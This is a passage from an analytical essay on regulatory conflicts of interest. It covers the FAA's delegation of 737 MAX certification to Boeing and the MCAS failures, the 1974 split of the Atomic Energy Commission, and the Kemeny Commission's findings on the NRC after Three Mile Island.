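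A company can accept recommendations and still struggle to change its habits. In May 2024 Boeing surveyed about 2,100 workers, and fewer than half of the front-line manufacturing staff said that schedule pressure had not led their team to lower its standards, according to Gulf News' *May survey results were released in a memo ahead of a hearing*. Most of these workers were not the engineers who make findings for the FAA, but they worked to the same company's deadlines.

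### Who made the decisions about MCAS

Unit members were involved at the points where the certification of MCAS went wrong, as one would expect if the conflict of interest caused the MAX's flaws, but they seldom made the decisions.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim (2013) | Boeing employees, with a unit member's agreement |
| Rely on one sensor | Boeing engineers, though a unit member questioned it in 2015 |
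| Make MCAS stronger at low speed (March 2016) | Boeing's senior managers on the MAX |
| Leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual (March 2016) | The FAA, at Boeing's request |
| Hand the plan for the flight control computers to Boeing (September 2016) | The FAA |
| Issue the amended type certificate (March 2017) | The FAA |

Unit members did have one important formal role. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA eventually delegated the safety documents on MCAS to them.

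The clearest failures of unit members were cases in which at least one of them knew of an issue but they did not tell the FAA. The House committee counted four: the 2013 plan, the pilot's slow response in the 2012 simulator test, the 2016 concern about repeated activation, and the cockpit alert that did not work on most MAX aircraft. In the 2016 case, Boeing reviewed the unit member's concern, concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made only minor adjustments. The committee acknowledged that not all four cases broke FAA rules.

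It is hard to say whether government engineers would have done better. An FAA engineer who asked the same questions could have insisted on an answer without risking a promotion at Boeing. But the concern about repeated activation arose after a Boeing test pilot had trouble with MCAS in flight, and an engineer who saw only the formal documents might never have thought to ask about it. Unit members noticed the danger partly because they worked inside the company. The evidence therefore supports the charge that some of Boeing's engineers saw the warning signs and nobody passed them on to the regulator, but not the broader charge that Boeing's engineers knowingly approved an unsafe system.

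The Senate staff's main remedies fit this narrower charge. The staff would keep delegation but have the FAA apply the limits that Congress set in 2020 and assign advisers to communicate directly with unit members. Boeing still set the unit members' pay in August 2022, but its chief safety officer said that every member had a named contact at the FAA by then.

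## The view that delegation is necessary and the FAA's oversight was at fault

Many people in the FAA and the aviation industry argue that the FAA can't certify modern airliners without the manufacturers' engineers, and that it failed with the MAX because it supervised those engineers poorly and learned too little about the aircraft. The U.S. Department of Transportation Special Committee, five experts whom the Secretary of Transportation appointed after the crashes, made this case at length. It called the term "self-certification" inaccurate, because delegates apply the FAA's standards under the agency's supervision.

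The dispute is much older than the MAX. In 1973 Congressman Jack Brooks said that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The head of the FAA replied that Congress had recognised the practical need for private expertise. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said the problems generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation rather than from delegation itself. Congress left the system in place and in 2018 told the FAA to work toward "full utilization" of delegation.

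### Expertise and staff

The engineers who develop a new technology usually understand it before anyone else. FAA engineers often come from industry, but the Special Committee heard that they can lose touch with the latest methods after leaving it. Unit members work with those methods every day and need at least eight years of engineering experience. Aviation authorities in Canada and the European Union also delegate some of their work.

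The other main argument for delegation is the FAA's workload. In early 2020 its certification service had about 1,340 staff, and there were about 7,500 designees in the private sector. From 2013 to 2017 the service issued 1,127 data sheets for type certificates, 4,173 approvals for modified designs, 10,340 approvals for parts, 2,128 authorisations for standard equipment and 1,809 orders to correct unsafe conditions. It also monitored American-designed aircraft in service around the world. The committee warned that without delegation, or many more engineers, a backlog would delay new aircraft and new safety equipment.

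The FAA could not have done all this work with the staff it had, but Congress could have paid for more. By Elias's figures, the certification service cost about $260 million a year for 1,350 staff, or roughly $190,000 per employee. At that rate, replacing Boeing's 1,004 engineering unit members one for one would cost about $190 million a year. That would increase the service's budget by nearly three-quarters, but it is small compared with the cost of two crashes and a 20-month grounding. Finding a thousand suitable engineers might be harder, since many of them already work for the companies the FAA regulates.

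Supervision also takes engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, 24 of them engineers. They covered five families of airliner, with two technical staff assigned to each, and some were new to the work. The review concluded that these shortages may have left too few FAA specialists on the MAX. The FAA delegates because it lacks staff, but that same lack makes delegation riskier.

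### The safety record

Defenders of delegation also point to the safety record. The Special Committee reported that deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019.

This is weak evidence about delegation. The committee itself credited better technology, training, procedures and oversight. The government had also relied on private delegates in earlier decades, when flying was far more dangerous, so delegation alone can't explain why it became safer. The choice of years also exaggerates the improvement. In 1996, the ValuJet and TWA 800 disasters killed 340 people within ten weeks. Both MAX crashes happened in fiscal year 2019 (October 2018 to September 2019), but the American figure leaves out all 346 deaths because foreign airlines were flying the planes.

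Flying became very safe under a system with extensive delegation. Anyone who claims that delegation must lead to frequent crashes has to explain that safety record.

### What the official reviews concluded

The Joint Authorities Technical Review had the narrowest subject, the MAX's flight control system, and examined it most closely. Its chairman, Christopher Hart, had once headed the National Transportation Safety Board. The team met for four weeks during 2019 and spent two of them reviewing certification documents held by Boeing. It concluded that even extensive delegation can be safe if the FAA is sufficiently involved and supervises the work properly. The FAA did not meet this condition on the MAX, because it knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's work independently. Hart also wrote that the team's recommendations did not address whether the ODA programme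 was desirable in general.

The Special Committee reviewed the whole certification process over six months, mostly through interviews and briefings. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process in good faith. It also called delegation "appropriate and effective" and warned against dismantling it. But the committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory" and did not evaluate the aircraft's systems. Its approval of delegation is therefore weaker evidence than the technical review's findings, which were based on documents.

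In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published an audit of the MAX's certification and the FAA's oversight of Boeing's ODA. The OIG agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It also found that Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its members were independent enough, which supports the critics. The FAA had still not adopted a system for concentrating its oversight on the greatest risks, although the OIG had recommended tools for this in 2015. This delay weakens the defence that delegation only needs better oversight.

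None of the three reviews recommended abolishing delegation. All three found that the FAA had received incomplete or fragmented information about the aircraft. The Special Committee stated this more mildly than the others and attributed it to the project's complexity.

### How the FAA lost sight of MCAS

Boeing mentioned MCAS at meetings with the FAA in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it, according to Insurance Journal (2020). When Boeing applied to certify the MAX, it listed 12 significant changes from the older 737. MCAS had no entry of its own and came under the eleventh, "System revisions".

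The FAA relied on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, based on the Inspector General's audit, that the FAA did not focus on MCAS because Boeing did not single it out.

The certification documents made MCAS harder to understand. Many were revisions of those for the older 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's functional hazard assessment, and important assumptions behind the assessment remained in internal Boeing documents. The summary arrived when the aircraft was nearly ready for the FAA's official flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this "much too late" for the agency to influence the design.

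Some of the mistakes were in the FAA's own guidance. For certain malfunctions, the FAA told test pilots to wait three seconds after noticing the problem before they responded. Adding one second to notice it made four seconds, which manufacturers seemed to treat as the time an ordinary pilot would need. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move slightly more than one degree, which a pilot should have been able to overcome.

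The technical review found no studies that supported these times. The FAA's own research had shown that private pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. A NASA study found that working airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the problem. An FAA engineer who followed the agency's guidance might well have accepted Boeing's assumption, so having the FAA make the finding instead of Boeing would not have corrected this error.

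Another calculation should have prompted more questions. The probability of a "hazardous" MCAS failure had to be no more than one in 10 million. In its safety assessment, Boeing multiplied the system's failure rate by a one in 1,000 probability that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions, so the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 and still meet the limit. This is valid only if the failure is hazardous solely in those rare conditions, but both crashes began with false readings during ordinary climbs. The review team said the calculation did not follow the standard industry approach. It also found that Boeing had combined parts of several FAA guidance documents, with no formal record of which parts applied.

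### Whether delegation made concealment easier

The critics reply that a company can more easily withhold information from a regulator that does not do the work itself. The Inspector General's 2020 report concluded that Boeing had failed to tell the FAA "the scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes to MCAS, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). If FAA engineers had done the hazard assessment themselves, they would have had to find out how many sensors MCAS used and how far it could move the stabiliser.

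Defenders of delegation can fairly reply that the FAA was responsible for the plan for the flight control computers until September 2016, and its engineers still did not discover the danger. Delegation therefore can't be the whole explanation. The Special Committee also stressed that Boeing took over this work only after several years of review and discussion.

But even when the FAA kept a plan, its engineers mainly reviewed what Boeing sent them rather than doing the analysis themselves. Gates reported that after the Lion Air crash, the FAA studied the information Boeing had provided and concluded that an independent reviewer of the safety assessment could not have fully understood how MCAS worked. More FAA staff might have asked better questions, but they would have been reading the same incomplete documents.

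The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This judgement is hypothetical, but it comes from specialists who had studied the documents. It suggests that delegation contributed to the failure, though it was not the only cause. Whether Boeing or the FAA signed the finding, the FAA needed fuller information from Boeing and enough engineers to investigate it.

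### The 2020 reform law

Congress kept delegation but required manufacturers to disclose more. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, an airliner manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, and explain what the system is for, how it works and how it could fail. The manufacturer must also disclose any handling problem that requires software to correct, and report later changes that materially affect what it has told the agency. These duties apply even when the FAA has delegated the finding of compliance. Almost all of them would have applied to MCAS, and the duty to report changes would have covered its extension to low speeds in March 2016.

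Besides these duties, the Act limits the delegation of safety-critical findings, requires the FAA to approve new unit members and bans interference with their work. The ban covers undue pressure and giving unit members work that conflicts with their certification duties. According to Fierce Electronics, the FAA said the Act allowed it to fine manufacturers more heavily for such pressure.

Manufacturers must also set up safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks, and have the FAA approve them. Congress also repealed two provisions of the 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, in part by using delegation as fully as possible. The repeal lends some support to both the FAA and its critics, because the agency had delegated so much partly on Congress's instructions, and Congress had now decided that those instructions went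 too far.

The FAA has carried out much of the programme, but slowly. It accepted all 14 recommendations in the Inspector General's 2021 audit and set target dates that ran to the end of 2025. In June 2026 the Inspector General's office still listed two as open. One is to update the rule on changed aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs. The other is to write clearer procedures for the FAA group that evaluates pilot training. Both concern weaknesses that helped MCAS get approved, and the first applies to any new version of an existing airliner.

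Most of the recommendations are therefore closed, but a new procedure doesn't guarantee that people will behave differently. The 2024 expert panel found that Boeing managers could still retaliate against unit members more than three years after Congress prohibited interference.

### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The approval of the MAX 7, the smallest of the family, gives some idea of how the reformed process works. The plane first flew in March 2018, and the FAA approved it on 3 August 2026, more than eight years later. Certification of the MAX 8 had taken only about 14 months from the start of its test flights.

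Before approving the MAX 7, the FAA required Boeing to update the flight-control software, improve the cockpit alerts and redesign the engine anti-ice system to prevent overheating, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026). These changes are better evidence of stricter scrutiny than the length of the delay, which also reflected the pandemic and Boeing's technical problems. But they don't show who found the faults. If Boeing's engineers found them and told the FAA, that would support the defenders' view that delegation can work when the manufacturer is open with the regulator.

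The MAX 10, the largest version, took about as long. Boeing introduced it in 2017, and the FAA approved it on 20 October 2026 after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Boeing once expected to deliver the first one in 2023 and now expects to deliver it in 2027.

Neither ABC News nor OPB reported how many certification plans the FAA kept on these aircraft. For the MAX 8, the Inspector General's timeline showed the delegated share rising from 32% to 87%. Without similar figures for the two later models, we cannot tell whether the FAA did more of the work itself or mainly demanded more from Boeing.

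The long wait also gives some support to the defenders' warning about backlogs. By October 2026 airlines were waiting for 1,555 MAX 10s, more than 30% of all outstanding MAX orders. But the FAA was still delegating work while it reviewed these aircraft, so the delay can't show how much longer certification would take without delegation.

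## Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974

Critics of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) objected that the five commissioners who licensed reactors also had to help the nuclear industry grow. Government staff did the checking at the AEC, whereas the arguments over the 737 MAX were about how much of the checking Boeing's employees should do.

### One agency with both tasks

In 1946, Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both developing and controlling atomic energy. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) traces the idea to an American proposal for a multinational corporation that would develop the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Soviet Union did not support the plan, but Congress adopted its structure at home. Combining the two roles caused little conflict at first, because the government owned every reactor and had no private nuclear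 industry to regulate.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors. It told the AEC to "encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy and to write rules protecting the public from radiation. The agency also kept its original job of making nuclear weapons. Walker and Wellock, both historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) that the country had no immediate need for nuclear electricity. Congress acted mainly because it feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead, and because it wanted to show that atomic energy could do more than destroy cities.

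Electricity companies were hesitant to build nuclear plants because they would cost more than coal plants and nobody could rule out an accident. The AEC therefore began subsidising some of the reactors it would have to judge. It offered to do research for the companies in its own laboratories, to pay for some of the companies' own research, and to waive its charges for nuclear fuel for seven years.

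There were practical reasons for having one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power. The technology was too new for fixed standards, so the AEC had to judge each application individually, and few people were qualified to do it. An accident could also ruin the young industry, so its promoters had reason to care about safety. But AEC officials also worried about strict rules. In 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby warned that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

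### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The AEC answered to one committee in Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which consisted of nine senators and nine representatives. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) explains that the AEC could not turn to another committee if it lost this one's support, although other federal agencies often can. Both chambers sent the committee every bill on atomic energy and usually passed what it recommended. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of all the agency's activities, and by the early 1960s the committee also authorised the AEC's entire budget.

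The committee wanted nuclear power to be safe, but it also wanted plants built quickly. In 1956 two of its Democrats, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, introduced a bill ordering the AEC to build six nuclear plants, each of a different design, because they thought private industry was moving too slowly. The bill failed narrowly, but it put the AEC under pressure to show results. In later years the committee often complained that licensing procedures were holding the industry back.

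Holifield, nicknamed "Mr. Atomic Energy", served on the committee from its creation until he retired in 1974. In his last term he also chaired its subcommittee on licensing and regulation, according to a membership list from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Congress's main overseers of reactor safety therefore had the same two aims as the agency they oversaw.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type that produces more plutonium than it consumes, and engineers had much less experience with it than with water-cooled reactors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, concluded that there was too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the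 public.

But this was also the first application under the AEC's subsidy programme, and the agency's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was anxious to show Congress some progress. At a House hearing in June 1956, with the application still under review, Strauss announced that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend the ceremony. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the experts' doubts. The Joint Committee asked for their report, but the AEC would hand it over only if the committee kept it confidential, which the committee refused to do. The AEC also turned down a request from the governor of Michigan.

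On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to grant the construction permit. The AEC's staff had recommended it because the company had agreed to run tests that would answer the experts' questions. The commissioners called the permit "conditional", meaning that the company had to resolve those questions before it could operate the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he feared that waiting "might delay a very important program".

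The vote is the clearest case of promotion changing a safety decision, because a commissioner in the majority gave the programme's progress as his reason. It put nobody in immediate danger, since a construction permit did not allow anyone to run the reactor. But the AEC would find it harder to refuse permission to run the reactor later, when that meant stopping a company that had already paid for it.

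Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked its staff whether Congress should divide the AEC. They advised against it, mainly because they thought an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead required the expert panel to review every reactor application and publish its advice, and required the AEC to hold a public hearing on each application.

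The AEC disliked these reforms, which meant more openness about safety, but it accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted to help the industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government would cover up to $500 million of the damage from a reactor accident, on top of the $60 million available from private insurers. General Electric had said it would stop work on a plant under construction if Congress did not pass such a law. Anderson chose the $500 million limit rather arbitrarily, according to Walker and Wellock. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage.

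### Separate staffs under the same commissioners

The AEC then tried to separate the two tasks internally. In 1961 it had Harold Price, the head of its regulatory staff, report directly to the commissioners instead of to the general manager, who ran the agency's day-to-day operations. In 1963 it moved the regulatory staff from its headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to offices in Bethesda.

In between, the AEC created licensing boards, made up mostly of outsiders, to hold the public hearings. It also barred staff who had worked on a licensing case from discussing it privately with the board or the commissioners once the hearing was announced.

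The general manager could no longer give Price orders, but the commissioners still could, and they were responsible for promoting atomic energy as well as regulating it. Price once told the Joint Committee, "I work for the Commission and I work under their policy guidance." The critics objected to the commissioners' conflicting duties, which a new reporting line and a different building did not change.

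The regulators were also short of staff. Utilities ordered four nuclear plants in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. Walker writes that people who feared regulatory interference in their own programmes could see a small, overburdened regulatory staff as an advantage.

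Although the AEC had a mandate to promote nuclear power, its regulators did not approve applications automatically, and the industry didn't feel that the agency was on its side. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, and one utility executive called licensing "a modern day Spanish Inquisition".

### Radiation, waste heat and the Calvert Cliffs ruling

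In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at a laboratory the AEC funded, attacked its limits on radiation from nuclear plants. The rules allowed a plant to expose a person at its boundary to 0.5 rem a year (a rem measures the biological effect of radiation) and set a lower average limit for large populations. Gofman and Tamplin estimated that if everyone in the country received that lower dose, there would be 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year. They later raised the estimate to 32,000.

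The AEC replied that its critics had extrapolated from the effects of much higher doses, and that the whole country could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's fence. Most radiation specialists agreed with the AEC. In 1968 most plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity allowed in liquids and less than 1% of that allowed in gases. The agency had also based its limits on advice from independent scientific committees, so there is little sign that its role in promoting nuclear power had loosened those limits.

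The dispute is better evidence that the AEC's two roles made people distrust it. In June 1971 it proposed cutting the permitted releases by a factor of about 100, but many critics still doubted that it would enforce the new limits. The timing added to the distrust, because the agency proposed the cut only after a public attack, even though most plants' releases were already far below the old limits.

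The AEC's role in promoting nuclear power had a more direct effect in a dispute over waste heat. Nuclear plants discharged warm water into rivers and lakes, which could harm fish. The AEC said it had no legal power to regulate anything except radiation, and the courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed to give it power over waste heat, the AEC opposed their bills unless plants burning fossil fuels had to meet the same conditions. It feared that the cost of cooling equipment would make nuclear power less competitive. An agency responsible only for safety would have had much less reason to worry about that.

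The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments instead of making its own. Its licensing boards would consider environmental questions only if a hearing participant raised them, and not at all before March 1971. The AEC chose this approach partly because its regulators were already overworked and it believed nuclear plants were better for the environment than coal, but mainly, according to Walker and Wellock, because it feared licensing delays.

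Environmental groups sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of the National Environmental Policy Act "makes a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, persuaded the other commissioners not to appeal. In October he told industry executives not to expect the AEC to "fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". He wanted the agency to act as a referee, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 still required it to promote nuclear power.

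### The core cooling hearings

The most damaging dispute concerned what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water. Radioactive decay keeps the fuel hot even after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to flood the core before it melts. Experts had long assumed that the containment building around the reactor would hold in the radioactivity even after a meltdown. In October 1967 an AEC task force concluded that in some circumstances it might not. Public safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, but there was very little experimental evidence that it would work.

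The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s to provide that evidence, but the project was always late, partly because of weak management and a change of design. The AEC also diverted money from this and other safety research on existing reactors to developing the fast breeder, despite complaints from its regulatory staff and its expert panel. The development programme therefore left the regulators without the data they needed.

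In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency coolant ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was only nine inches long, compared with 12 feet for a power reactor's core, and its design differed in other ways, so the tests could not show that a real system would fail. But nobody had expected the result, which cast doubt on the calculations that the AEC used to predict such accidents.

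The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and withheld information about them even from the Joint Committee. At the time it was under pressure to license plants faster and was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971 it published interim rules for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Some plants would have to run at lower power to meet the rules. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest against the misuse of technology, called them "operationally vague and meaningless", and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's doubts.

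The AEC then held public hearings, hoping to settle the question for all plants at once. They ran from January 1972 to July 1973, took up 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. At the hearings, the AEC's own experts disagreed about the value of the interim rules, often in testimony that made front-page news. The final rule made what Walker and Wellock call "some small but important revisions".

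A regulator that did not also have to promote nuclear power would have had no breeder programme to protect, and so less reason to hide the test results or to rush out rules before its task force had reported. It would still have faced the same uncertainty about how water and steam behave in a damaged reactor, and its experts might have disagreed just as much.

### How the energy crisis produced the law

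By 1973 few people defended the AEC as a regulator, but the bill that abolished it began as a plan to reorganise energy research. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the Senate's version of the bill, traces that plan to January 1971, when Nixon proposed a large new department of natural resources. The department would have controlled the policy and funding of the AEC's research, but the AEC would have survived and kept its regulators.

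On 29 June 1973, Nixon first proposed separating reactor licensing from the AEC's development work. The AEC's laboratories and development work would move into an Energy Research and Development Administration, which would also study coal, solar power and other sources, while a separate commission would license reactors. The Arab oil embargo began a few months later, so it can't have been the original reason for the split. But it made energy urgent, and in November Nixon asked Congress to deal with the two new agencies separately from the rest of his reorganisation so that they could start sooner.

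The AEC supported the bill. Its chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, was among the administration witnesses who urged Congress to act without delay. When the bill reached President Ford, the AEC recommended that he sign it, according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974). The House bill's main sponsor was Holifield, one of nuclear power's strongest supporters in Congress.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has acknowledged that both the nuclear industry and antinuclear activists welcomed its creation, for different reasons. Walker and Wellock write that Nixon, a supporter of nuclear power, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. Opponents of nuclear power hoped for stricter regulation.

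The Nixon administration's bill did little to strengthen safety regulation. It would have renamed the AEC's regulatory division but otherwise kept it as it was, and left the existing commissioners in place without new Senate confirmation. The Senate committee thought this inadequate. After hearing from critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, it rewrote the bill to require Senate confirmation and give the regulators their own research office. It also added penalties for companies that failed to report dangerous defects.

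Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) notes that the research agency lasted less than three years before Congress merged it into the new Department of Energy in October 1977.

Energy policy explains the timing of the Act better than safety does. The budget office's memo to Ford listed the consolidation of energy research as the first of the Act's three purposes. The second was the separation of promotion from regulation, which the memo called "a reform long sought by many groups". But energy policy alone can't explain why Congress created an independent regulator with its own research staff. Disputes over safety had made it hard to defend having one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power, and the reorganisation gave Congress a chance to separate the two roles.

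### The case for separation

AEC officials were responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Reactor safety often required a judgement about accidents that had never happened, while a new plant was a visible achievement. Walker and Wellock write that officials found it easier to assume that safety questions would be resolved than to assume that companies would build reactors. Officials could sincerely believe that a risk was small and still be too quick to give a project the benefit of the doubt, so advocates of separation did not have to show that anyone was dishonest or careless.

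The two tasks also competed for the commissioners' time and the agency's money. The Senate Committee on Government Operations called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". In fiscal year 1969, the division received $9 million of the $239 million that the AEC budgeted for developing and regulating civilian reactors, or less than 4%. By 1974, its share had risen to 14%, or $54 million of $386 million. So the AEC could strengthen regulation without a split, but the committee doubted that the increase would be enough. The AEC expected the number of reactors in the country to grow from 43 to about 1,000 by the end of the century.

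The committee's most specific concern was that the AEC's development side managed the safety research, so the regulators depended on it for information about the reactors it was promoting. The committee wanted the regulators to have their own researchers, with access to the government's laboratories. This would have addressed the problem in the core cooling dispute, where the regulators could complain about the missing tests but did not control the money for them.

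The old objection that there were too few experts to staff two agencies had also weakened. By 1974 the AEC's regulatory division had about 1,400 employees.

### The same people and the same rules

Nearly all of the NRC's staff and functions came from that division. The new agency licensed reactors and wrote rules much as before, and the 1954 Act remained part of its legal basis. If years of working for a promotional agency had shaped how the staff judged risk, renaming the agency would not change that. The NRC also inherited the safety questions that the AEC had left unresolved.

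This objection is strong against the administration's original bill, which would have changed little besides the name, but weaker against the law Congress passed. The reforms of 1961 and 1963 had moved the regulatory staff but left them under commissioners who also had to promote nuclear power. The 1974 Act put them under commissioners whose job was regulation, and that remained the focus until the agency's mandate changed in 2024 and 2025. The same engineer could now recommend delaying a reactor to people who weren't responsible for getting it built.

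The NRC also had a larger budget than the AEC's regulators. The Senate committee expected its operating budget to be about $125 million in fiscal year 1975, compared with $54 million for the regulators the year before, with the largest increases in reactor safety and safety research. Some of that was research money from another part of the AEC's budget, but the regulators would now decide how to spend it.

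Splitting the AEC could not correct every weakness in its regulation, because some had little to do with its role in promoting nuclear power. An internal AEC study had found the protection of bomb-grade material at private companies "entirely inadequate", partly because the regulatory division paid more attention to reactor safety. An independent agency would still have to divide its attention between the two, so Congress gave nuclear materials their own office. Reorganization also could not correct an assumption that the regulators shared with the industry. Until the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, both expected that a serious loss of cooling water would most likely begin with a break in a large pipe.

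## Three Mile Island and the view that separation was not enough

The NRC was four years old when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its commissioners had no duty to promote nuclear power, but investigators found in the agency some of the faults that critics had seen in the AEC. Many of them concluded that Congress had separated regulation from promotion on paper without changing how the regulators thought.

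### A stuck valve and a warning that did not travel

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They concluded from another instrument that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

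The containment building held in most of the radioactivity. Studies of the doses people received found a negligible effect on their physical health, according to *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress.

The same thing had happened 18 months earlier, in September 1977, at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling for the same mistaken reason. They were luckier because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, and one of the company's engineers warned colleagues that the same event at full power might have damaged the core. But nobody told operators at other plants how to respond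 to one.

The NRC had no reliable way to learn from trouble at one plant and tell the others. A wish to promote nuclear power is an unlikely explanation for this failure, since anyone who wanted the industry to grow had good reason to spread the warning.

### Who investigated

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed 12 people to investigate it. The chairman was John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College who had worked at Los Alamos during the war. Carter's order barred full-time employees of the executive branch from serving. The members included the governor of Arizona, a former head of Texas Instruments, a trade union president, a professor of nuclear engineering, a sociologist, a journalist and a woman who lived near the plant. Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, called the group "one of the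 most diverse groups I have ever worked with".

In May 1979 Congress gave the Kemeny Commission the power to issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Its staff grew to more than 60 people, including engineers, physicians, lawyers and sociologists. They took more than 150 depositions, read hundreds of thousands of pages and had national laboratories run computer analyses of the accident. The members held 12 days of public hearings and finished their report that October.

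### What the Kemeny Commission found at the NRC

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the NRC, as it was then organised and staffed, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. The agency was so occupied with licensing new plants that it paid too little attention to the ones already running. The lost warning from Davis-Besse, for example, concerned how people operated a plant that the NRC had already licensed.

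The investigators also found that the belief that nuclear plants were safe had become a conviction. Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona, called this the "accidents can't happen" syndrome. It affected which equipment the regulators examined. They had focused on large pipe breaks and given little attention to small leaks that operators might misunderstand. The relief valve was not classed as "safety-related" because a second valve behind it could stop a leak, and the second valve was excluded because the relief valve was in front of it.

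The Kemeny Commission reported evidence that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. It criticised the fact that the NRC could label a safety problem "generic" if it affected many plants, and go on licensing plants while the problem remained unsolved. It also criticised the agency's reluctance to apply new standards to plants it had already licensed.

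Both habits suited the industry, but an overworked agency with no wish to promote nuclear power might also postpone its hardest problems. The habits are therefore weaker evidence of a promotional attitude than the Fermi vote of 1956, which a commissioner openly justified by the programme's progress. It is still plausible that the NRC inherited such an attitude from the AEC, because it had taken over the AEC's regulatory staff.

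Some members thought the report went too far, and others thought it was too mild. Thomas Pigford, the nuclear engineer, stressed that the safety equipment had worked despite the operators' errors and that the containment would have survived even a complete meltdown. He also objected that the investigators had drawn conclusions about the whole industry from an in-depth study of one accident, though they had questioned almost nobody from companies unconnected with the accident. This is a fair criticism of what the report implied about other utilities, but it matters less for the findings about the NRC, which the staff had investigated directly.

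Russell Peterson, a former governor of Delaware who led an environmental group, complained that the investigators were not free of the "mindset" they criticised. He regretted that no technically qualified critic of nuclear safety had examined their work.

The members also disagreed about whether to stop building plants. One proposal would have halted new construction permits until the President and Congress had considered the investigations. It needed seven votes and got six, including Kemeny's, with four against and two abstentions. Pigford wrote that the group had rejected a moratorium by eight votes to four, which matches the support Kemeny reported for a stronger version. Eight of the 12 members voted for at least one form of halt, but they could not agree on the conditions.

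### One administrator or five commissioners

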